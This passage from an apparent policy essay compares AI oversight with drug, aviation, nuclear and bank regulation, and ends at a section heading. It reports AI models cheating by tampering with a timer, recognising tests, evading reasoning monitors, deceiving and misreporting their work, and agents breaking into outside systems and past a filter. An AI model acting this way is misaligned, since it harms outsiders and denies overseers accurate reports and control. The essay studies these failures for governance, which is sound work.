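The use is harder to define, because a request to find weaknesses in a program may come from an engineer who wants to repair them or from a criminal. Anthropic checks requests with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for signs of danger. They block harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a margin of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin stops more attacks but blocks more honest users. Whoever sets the margin has to weigh possible attacks against the bugs that defenders may miss because their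 requests were blocked.

An AI product can also change during testing. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November, and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. One early version, tested with the outer classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout testing.

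This is a good argument for outside testing. But SecureBio had only a week to test the launch candidates, and a perfect score is weaker evidence when the developer already knows that the model failed the same test earlier.

Developers keep changing their safeguards after release, and customers connect models to new tools. Freezing the product would delay urgent repairs. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. A similar plan could cover a new classifier, though probably not a new model.

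### How good the tests are

Some AI tests contain mistakes. In 2025 researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests that the UN panel cites. Another team found that an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline customer-service tasks in the benchmark τ-bench. Testers can correct such mistakes, but a regulator that relied on the original scores could have made the wrong decision.

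A test can also give very different results depending on how strictly researchers score it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates the longest task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In August 2025 it put the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes if the model had to succeed half the time, but only about 25 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The other two rows of the table are the author's own rough extensions of that curve.

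| Success rate required | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

A hospital that lets an agent order medicines would want at least the 99% figure, but a government worried about hackers should look at the 10% figure, because a hacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

Scorers also have to decide how to count cheating. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. Counting those attempts as successes exaggerates what the model can do, but counting them as failures may underestimate it, since the model might have been able to succeed without cheating.

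A good test may not stay useful for long. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI said the results showed only the minimum the model could do, so the hardest test available could not establish an upper limit.

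### Models that notice the test

Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found signs of such recognition in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the company's own safety report, called a system card, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

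A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise acts as it would in real use. Then:

real failure rate = observed failure rate ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model recognises 41.1% of the tests, the real failure rate is 1.7 times the observed one, which is a tolerable error. But if it recognises 99%, the real rate is 100 times the observed one. Researchers may not know how many of the tests the model recognises, because they can miss recognition that it doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Monitoring that reasoning is also becoming less reliable, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading it in some tests.

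Outside testers disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's capabilities. On biology, OpenAI's broader tests showed slightly lower scores than before, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found mixed results. On cybersecurity, AISI placed the model at the frontier, while the firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model noticed some tests and did worse on them, intentionally or not. The testers' use of different tasks might explain the disagreement just as well.

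Even if models never noticed they were being tested, tests could miss rare failures. A developer who runs 100,000 independent test tasks without a serious failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If customers then give the model 10 million similar tasks a day, it could still fail seriously up to about 300 times a day. OpenAI acknowledges in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

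### Drug trials also began badly

Supporters of prior approval can reply that medicine once had poor tests too, and that those tests improved because the law demanded it. Before 1962, American companies often backed their drugs with doctors' opinions and small studies that had no comparison group. The 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and in 1970 the FDA spelled out what that meant. The agency also re-examined drugs it had let onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of about 3,400 products ineffective. On this view, a government that waits for good AI tests before requiring them will wait too long, because companies have little reason to pay for tests that might keep their products off the market.

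This is a strong argument for making companies pay for better tests, but a weaker one for expecting approval to become reliable soon. Researchers had developed the randomised trial by the late 1940s, so the 1962 law mainly forced companies to adopt a method that already worked. AI researchers have no comparable method that a law could require. Improvements in drug trials also accumulated because the human body stayed the same, whereas each new generation of models can make the previous generation's tests too easy.

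When models can recognise tests, AI testers can try making the tests look like ordinary work. Drug trials use a similar method. Patients who know they are getting a new drug often feel better for that reason alone, so researchers give some patients a placebo and don't tell anyone who got which. AI testers may find this harder than doctors do, because a model's training data can include descriptions of earlier tests.

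### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training AI agents, some of the agents accessed outside computer systems without permission. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity exercise. Later investigations found unauthorised access to systems run by the United Nations and the Australian government. Another agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet.

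A regulator who approved models only at release would have acted too late to prevent the harm, because outsiders were at risk as soon as a company gave capable agents tools and failed to isolate them properly. Even an excellent review a month later might not have covered the company's test environment.

Open entry would have failed for much the same reason. It relies on the law to deal with harm from products after release, but these agents weren't working for a customer. A victim could still sue the company for running a test carelessly, which gives companies some reason to take care. But the victim would have to find out who was responsible, and compensation would come only after the damage.

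Nuclear regulation and laboratory biology impose safeguards at the right stage, before dangerous work begins. A nuclear regulator licenses a reactor before the operator loads fuel and keeps inspecting it while it runs. Biologists must have suitable containment in place before they start an experiment with a dangerous microbe. An AI licence could similarly require a company to isolate its training and testing sites, monitor its agents, report any escape and be able to stop a run quickly.

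OpenAI adopted some of these precautions after the incidents. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It later introduced monitoring that should flag abnormal behaviour within 15 minutes. After a further pause, it resumed training its most capable systems only without internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A licence could have required such measures before the first incident.

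Containment also lowers the standard the tests must meet, because staff don't need to predict exactly what an agent will do if it can't reach anyone else's computers. But one badly configured connection can break containment, and agents that never use the internet may be harder to train for work that depends on it. Containment also ends when the company releases the model to the public.

Aviation and medicine have rules for this earlier stage too, though people who propose an FAA or FDA for AI tend to focus on final approval. American test pilots must fly new aircraft over open water or thinly populated areas with little air traffic, and a drug company needs the FDA's permission before it tries a new drug on people. The incidents are a reason to copy these rules first. Such rules would protect outsiders even if nobody yet knew how to certify a finished model.

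### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos on 9 June. The US government had helped to test Fable 5 before its release, but three days after the release it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a way to unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

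The export controls of 12 June applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees and led the company to shut down both models. The government's letter cited national security but didn't explain the concern in detail.

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. It says that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, Fable added little to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but its account gave outsiders something specific to check, which the government's letter did not.

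Access returned in stages, beginning on 26 June, when officials approved Mythos for a set of American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable was available worldwide the next day, while Mythos remained restricted. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic says government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

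Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The process was less like the FDA's than the word "approve" suggests, because officials used export law on a model that was already on sale, and the company had no standard for what would satisfy them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's stumbles over AI policy illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports.

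More testing alone might not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic and the government both knew that someone had got past a safeguard, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. Aviation's severity categories, from "minor" to "catastrophic", help settle such questions. Anthropic is drafting a similar common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Somebody would still have to decide which score should keep a model off the market.

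### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. The company made this decision, not a government. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company kept the underlying model for further training.

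OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. In most alignment tests it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 off the market, though it may be milder. Outsiders can't easily judge, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the deciding tests and decided when the model had passed. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, Asianet Newsable reports.

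The decision does show that current tests can be good enough to justify rejecting a model. A failed test is direct evidence of a fault, but passing covers only the situations the testers tried. A regulator could therefore block models that fail agreed tests without certifying that the rest are safe. Today's evidence supports this more limited power much better than it supports one like the FDA's.

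### What would justify full approval

The most convincing evidence would be accurate prediction. Before a release, independent testers could publish how often they expect a model to exceed its authority or help with an attack, then compare those forecasts with what happens in use. If the forecasts were roughly right for several generations of models from different companies, a regulator could start to trust the testers' results. Companies would have to share reliable records of their models' failures, including embarrassing ones.

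Separate teams should also reach similar conclusions when they get the same model and enough time, which didn't happen with GPT-6.2 Astra. And testers should be able to find deliberately hidden faults. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The result is encouraging for a regulator with full access, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The exercise would be much harder, and more informative, with models that are good at recognising tests.

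None of this would show that a model meets the airliner standard of less than one catastrophe per billion hours of use. To calculate such a rate, as aircraft engineers do, AI researchers would need to understand a model's internal workings much better.

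## Which precedents shaped the institutions built since 2023

Since 2023, governments and companies have built institutions for AI without waiting for better tests. They have passed laws, founded testing institutes, signed commitments and let outside researchers into laboratories. The precedents people mentioned are easy to find, but it is harder to tell which ones shaped these institutions, because a politician can praise the IAEA in a speech and then set up something quite unlike it.

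### Three signs of influence

Three signs suggest that a precedent shaped an institution. Each is stronger evidence than the one before:

1. The founders name the precedent.
2. The founding text copies its structure, such as its procedures or its division of labour.
3. The new body has the same powers.

Naming a precedent is weak evidence that it shaped an institution, because people can cite one without acting on it. In June 2026 Dario Amodei wanted AI models to pass technical inspections like the FAA's for aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By September he was citing bank supervisors as a precedent for placing outside evaluators in AI companies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he also offered the SALT missile agreements as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself, and objects that satellites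 can count missiles but can't measure how fast a model is improving. Only the bank comparison has led to a working arrangement so far.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the rush of proposals for new international bodies. It said at the time that the Act would follow the "New Legislative Framework", the EU's usual method for products such as toys and lifts. The method has five steps:

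1. The law sets general requirements.
2. European standards bodies work out the technical details.
3. The manufacturer checks that its product complies, which is called conformity assessment. For some products an independent body must check too.
4. The manufacturer adds the CE mark and can then sell the product throughout the EU.
5. National authorities watch the market and can make a company withdraw or recall a dangerous product.

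The Act sets out nearly the same steps for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it shows all three signs. Companies may assess most of these systems themselves, which in that respect makes the Act closer to the law on toys than to the certification of airliners.

Product law was a poor fit for general-purpose models because it starts from what the manufacturer intends a product to do. The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no rules for these models. Legislators added separate rules during the negotiations and strengthened them after the release of ChatGPT. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

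This part of the AI Act looks more like the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022. That law also places extra duties on the largest firms, which it defines as online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, and makes them assess "systemic risks" under the Commission's direct supervision. It also requires a yearly independent audit, which the AI Act does not.

### The British and American institutes

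The British institute began as a taskforce in April 2023, and the government said it was copying the success of the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Each team's head was a venture capitalist who reported to the prime minister. In June, newspapers reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted London to host a global AI watchdog like the IAEA. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, its third name that year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

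The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, says the institute "is not a regulator". The institute would test advanced models, do research and share information, but would not declare any model safe or decide whether a company could release it. The document compares some of the planned information sharing to practice in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety, but doesn't propose giving the institute the powers that nuclear or food inspectors have.

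The institute also housed the secretariat for what became the International AI Safety Report. Sunak had said in October 2023 that such a report should take inspiration from the IPCC, and he then set up something similar.

The United States placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurements and standards but doesn't regulate companies. In November 2024 the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks but 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The model also gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to testing voluntarily.

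In 2025, Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), which now belongs to the Cabinet Office, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British government said its institute would no longer focus on bias, which the 2023 document listed among the harms to test for. Neither institute gained the power to block a release.

Cooperation between such institutes began at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union at the session on testing, along with the main Western AI companies. China, which had joined the summit's general declaration the day before, is not on the list. An international network of institutes first met in November 2024, and its members have since tested the same models to see whether their results agree. National measurement laboratories have long compared their instruments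 in a similar way. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which describes its work better.

### Seoul, Strasbourg and the UN

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that would set thresholds for severe risk and describe the precautions their models would need. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below the threshold.

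Biology influenced the Seoul text indirectly, through the kind of policy Anthropic had modelled loosely on biosafety levels eight months earlier. The text generalises that kind of policy but doesn't mention biosafety. The companies left out the outside enforcement that had made the biologists' guidelines effective.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty explicitly builds on the Council's earlier conventions, but it is weaker than the most famous of them, the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody can take a government to court under the AI treaty. Governments may also choose how far to apply its detailed duties to private companies, and it exempts national security.

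When the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025, it also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments, companies and civil society meet there to discuss AI, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The chairs summarise the discussion, and nobody has to act on their summary. The nearest model is the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which has held similar non-binding discussions since 2006.

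In 2024, the UN's advisory body considered the more ambitious option of an international AI agency, including one that might monitor and verify compliance, but did not recommend founding it at that stage.

### American states

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government in regulating frontier developers. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York adds a registration requirement, and Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Anthropic supported all three measures, according to The Decoder.

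Experts advising California's governor drew lessons from tobacco and oil companies, which knew their products were harmful long before the public did. That history suggests requiring companies to disclose what they know, even if regulators can't yet decide what is safe. New York placed its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Neither state requires a licence for each new model, so their AI laws are more like financial disclosure rules than FDA approval.

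### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of checks:

1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
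3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

This is very close to how large American companies check their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, requires managers to assess their company's financial controls. An outside auditor checks the assessment, and independent directors oversee the auditor. The accord copies this structure without mentioning accounting.

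Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a public board inspects auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord does not copy these powers. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump calls it only morally binding. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with June's order on voluntary review before release.

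The White House may be moving towards firmer rules. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), Trump's new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. If the task force can enforce this, the requirement would resemble aircraft manufacturers' duty to report serious faults.

Companies choose and pay their own auditors, which is a well-known weakness of auditing. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from its other work for Enron than from auditing it. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with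 the companies they assess. For the same reason, Sarbanes-Oxley restricts the other work auditors can do for the companies they audit, but the accord has no such rule.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The idea of embedding evaluators came from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two and a half weeks before the accord. He wanted a team of outsiders with access like an employee's to report incidents, examine how a company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

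In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public, but it can't veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

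These terms took some bargaining. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports.

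OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

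The comparison with banks holds for structure, but METR lacks two powers that American bank regulators have. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice. However, METR can publish its reports, while examiners' reports on individual banks are normally secret.

A large bank also gets far more scrutiny than a frontier AI laboratory. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people can't audit a frontier laboratory when big banks have whole teams of resident examiners. But having many examiners isn't enough if nobody acts on their findings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, 31 warnings from its supervisors were still unresolved.

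Resident nuclear inspectors are another possible model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), and the commission can order a reactor to shut down. The inspectors work for a national safety regulator and play no part in the IAEA's search for secret weapons programmes. An American law could create similar posts in AI companies without a treaty. In November Amodei included embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation, which might eventually supply the missing powers.

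### Britain's dispute over access

Voluntary access to AI models can end quickly. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AISI test it. The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

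The United States reversed the policy in October. The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that AISI was soon evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident that access would continue but said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was.

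A foreign aviation regulator can refuse to approve an American aircraft, but AISI can't keep an American model out of Britain. Its position is more like that of IAEA inspectors in the United States or China, who see only what the government chooses to show them.

### The results

The table applies the three signs to each institution, and the judgements are the author's own. The row on scientific panels covers the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel.

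| Institution | Closest precedent | Founders named it | Text copies its structure | Same powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Product safety law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Digital Services Act | Not clearly | Partly | Mostly |
| British and American institutes, and the network | Measurement laboratories | Only in the United States | Partly | Yes, but these are slight |
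| Scientific panels | IPCC | Yes | Partly | Yes, to advise |
| Seoul commitments | Biosafety levels, through company policies | No | Partly | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights treaties | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| UN Global Dialogue | Internet Governance Forum | Not clearly | Yes | Yes, to discuss |
| State laws | Financial and consumer disclosure | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| White House accord | Financial auditing | No | Yes | No |
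| Embedded evaluators | Bank supervision | Yes | Yes | No |

The IAEA is probably the most cited of the six main precedents, but it doesn't appear in the table. Even the Norway–Finland declaration doesn't mention it. This supports the suspicion that the most popular precedent has had the least effect, although it isn't alone, since nobody has set up an ICAO-style system for certifying countries either. CERN has had slightly more effect, through Europe's small joint projects.

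Three years is a short time to set up a treaty organisation. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, so the lack of a similar organisation for AI today is weak evidence about what governments might build by 2035.

Product safety has had the strongest effect, but only through a single law, which is the only row with both a clear "yes" to every question and real power to remove a product from sale. Scientific assessment has spread further, shaping two international panels and much of the testing institutes' work. Few people proposed finance as a model in 2023, but it has since supplied the structure of the accord, the idea of embedded evaluators and the home of New York's AI office. Companies may find auditing attractive partly because they can choose the auditor.

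### Habit, cost and comparison

A sceptic could explain most of the table without supposing that anyone learned from a precedent. On this account, founders used familiar legal tools and existing departments, and speechwriters added the comparisons afterwards. The EU wrote a product law because its treaties give it strong powers to harmonise rules for its single market. The Council of Europe wrote a human rights treaty, as it usually does. California had incident reports sent to its emergency office, and New York set up an office in its financial regulator, because those departments already existed.

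The sceptic can also explain why AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Governments and companies were more likely to build an institution if it required them to give up less, whatever its advocates compared it to. An inspectorate would need the consent of the United States and China, and each would have to expose its most valuable technology. Governments can ignore a scientific panel, however, and the companies that signed the accord gave up very little.

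The comparisons could have influenced the designs, because they came first. Sunak cited the IPCC before governments had agreed to commission a report, and Amodei cited bank supervision before Anthropic had settled METR's terms. However, both men also chose options that required fairly little.

The two explanations overlap. When the Commission turned to product law out of habit, it was still using an earlier institution as a model, one its officials knew how to run. In the EU's case, adopting a familiar precedent also meant adopting its powers. Precedents from outside the founders' experience, such as the IPCC for Sunak and bank supervision for Anthropic, influenced the form of the new bodies but gave them no power over anyone. An advocate of nuclear-style inspection might therefore get further by citing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, whom American officials already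 know, than by citing the IAEA.

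## Using several precedents together

The AI institutions founded since 2023 have drawn on many precedents, often out of habit or convenience. Some researchers also want to draw on many precedents, but deliberately. They think no single precedent fits AI, so each should guide only the function it suits. For example, if training a frontier model most resembles nuclear technology and released weights most resemble encryption, neither precedent suits both stages.

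### A regime complex for AI

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect AI to end up with a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. Climate policy already works this way, with the UN climate convention, the IPCC, the Green Climate Fund, the development banks and a coalition of cities all dealing with the same problem.

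They think using separate bodies suits AI for three reasons. Governments need to make progress on science, access and military uses at the same time, and each body can specialise. Membership can vary, so every country might join one body while a smaller group with similar values or the relevant technology runs another. Governments can also start with non-binding agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty.

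Klein and Patrick combine features of several precedents. They like the IPCC's neutrality on policy, because governments regulate AI differently, but think its assessments take too long. They suggest separate panels for different aspects of AI, as the Montreal Protocol has for ozone, and early warnings like those the Financial Stability Board gives about banks and markets. They also see the appeal of ICAO's audits, but doubt that one agency could write standards for every use of AI. ICAO also gives votes only to governments, which is awkward when companies build the technology. The International Labour Organization is a possible alternative, since each national delegation has two government members, one employer and one worker.

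The drawbacks are considerable. When nobody coordinates them, institutions can duplicate one another's work or leave gaps. A government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another or create a rival, which political scientists call forum shopping. Klein and Patrick want states to agree on shared principles early and to include rivals in at least some of the bodies. The Norway–Finland declaration revived the search for a single solution two and a half years after they wrote that it had faded.

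### One agency or many

How many precedents to use and how many organisations to found are separate questions. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and others called for a single treaty that would combine worldwide limits on training compute, a CERN for AI safety and a compliance commission similar to the IAEA, according to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023).

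People who want one strong agency fear that states and companies will otherwise pick whichever body requires the least of them. American banks could do this before the financial crisis. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide was close to collapse within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

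*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a study for the World Internet Conference in Beijing, argues that AI's risks cross borders and that countries struggle to constrain them alone. It calls for a framework centred on the UN. It criticises fragmentation but also praises China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would add another body to the many that already exist.

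In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international organisations to compare a central AI body with several smaller ones. They thought a central body would have more political power and waste less effort, but might be slow and brittle, and strict rules would deter states from joining. A badly designed central body could be worse than several smaller ones, because governments would struggle to replace it.

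The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body gave the final rulings on trade disputes until December 2019. The United States had blocked new appointments, which left too few judges to hear cases. The European Union, China and others then set up a substitute among themselves.

Forum shopping can strengthen rules as well as weaken them. In the 1980s the United States wanted stronger protection for patents and copyright than it could get at the World Intellectual Property Organization, so it moved the subject into trade negotiations. These produced an enforceable agreement in 1994, though poorer countries had reason to dislike it.

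A single agency also does not stop companies from choosing a lenient authority. The International Maritime Organization sets safety rules for shipping, but the country where a ship is registered is mainly responsible for enforcing them, and some countries do very little. In 1982, European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports, where they can detain unsafe ones. These inspections partly make up for weak enforcement by the countries where ships are registered.

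A common body matters most where one careless member can hurt everyone. If an AI agent escapes from one laboratory and attacks a hospital, good containment at every other laboratory does not protect the patients. Scientific assessment gains less from centralisation, because a second panel can correct the first if the two are independent.

### Doing without analogies

Other critics would set the precedents aside and reason from AI's own properties. The computer scientist Boaz Barak comes close to this in Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*. He considers modern AI fundamentally new, and distrusts anyone who claims that it will certainly have some effect because it is just like something else. Even a metaphor he likes can mislead. He thinks human learning is a better guide to deep learning than statistics is, and human learning suggests that models should benefit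 greatly from training on easy material before hard material. When he wrote, he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration that they do.

But Barak says he isn't "anti metaphor". He accepts claims of the form "This aspect of AI is like X", and using several precedents together requires only claims of that kind. He was also discussing images of AI, such as parrots and genies, rather than models for institutions.

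A stricter critic could design rules around the facts that anyone can copy a model's weights and that models sometimes recognise tests. This approach has the advantage of accounting for features of AI that no precedent shares.

However, a designer can't work out from the properties of AI whether engineers will report mistakes that might cost them their jobs, or whether an inspector will go easy on a company that might hire him next year. The evidence on how people behave in such situations comes from earlier institutions, so a critic who ignores precedents altogether has to guess. It makes more sense to study AI directly to learn what needs controlling, and to study those institutions to learn how people respond to being controlled.

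### A procedure in five steps

A designer can do both by taking one function at a time:

1. Name the function precisely. "Make AI safe" is too broad to compare with anything, but "find out about every escape from a test site" is about right.
2. List the conditions under which the precedent worked, including dull ones such as who paid for it.
3. Check each condition against evidence about AI.
4. Keep the mechanism that did the work, and leave the rest of the institution behind.
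5. Write down what change in AI would end the match.

The last step, deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan, is easy to skip. In March 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu, American health officials decided to vaccinate the whole country, largely because they had the 1918 pandemic in mind. Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised them, asked at what point they should stop and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody gave him a proper answer. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government halted the programme after reports of a rare form of paralysis. The pandemic never came. The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May later urged officials to ask Alexander's question routinely.

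### The scientists' proposal of October 2026

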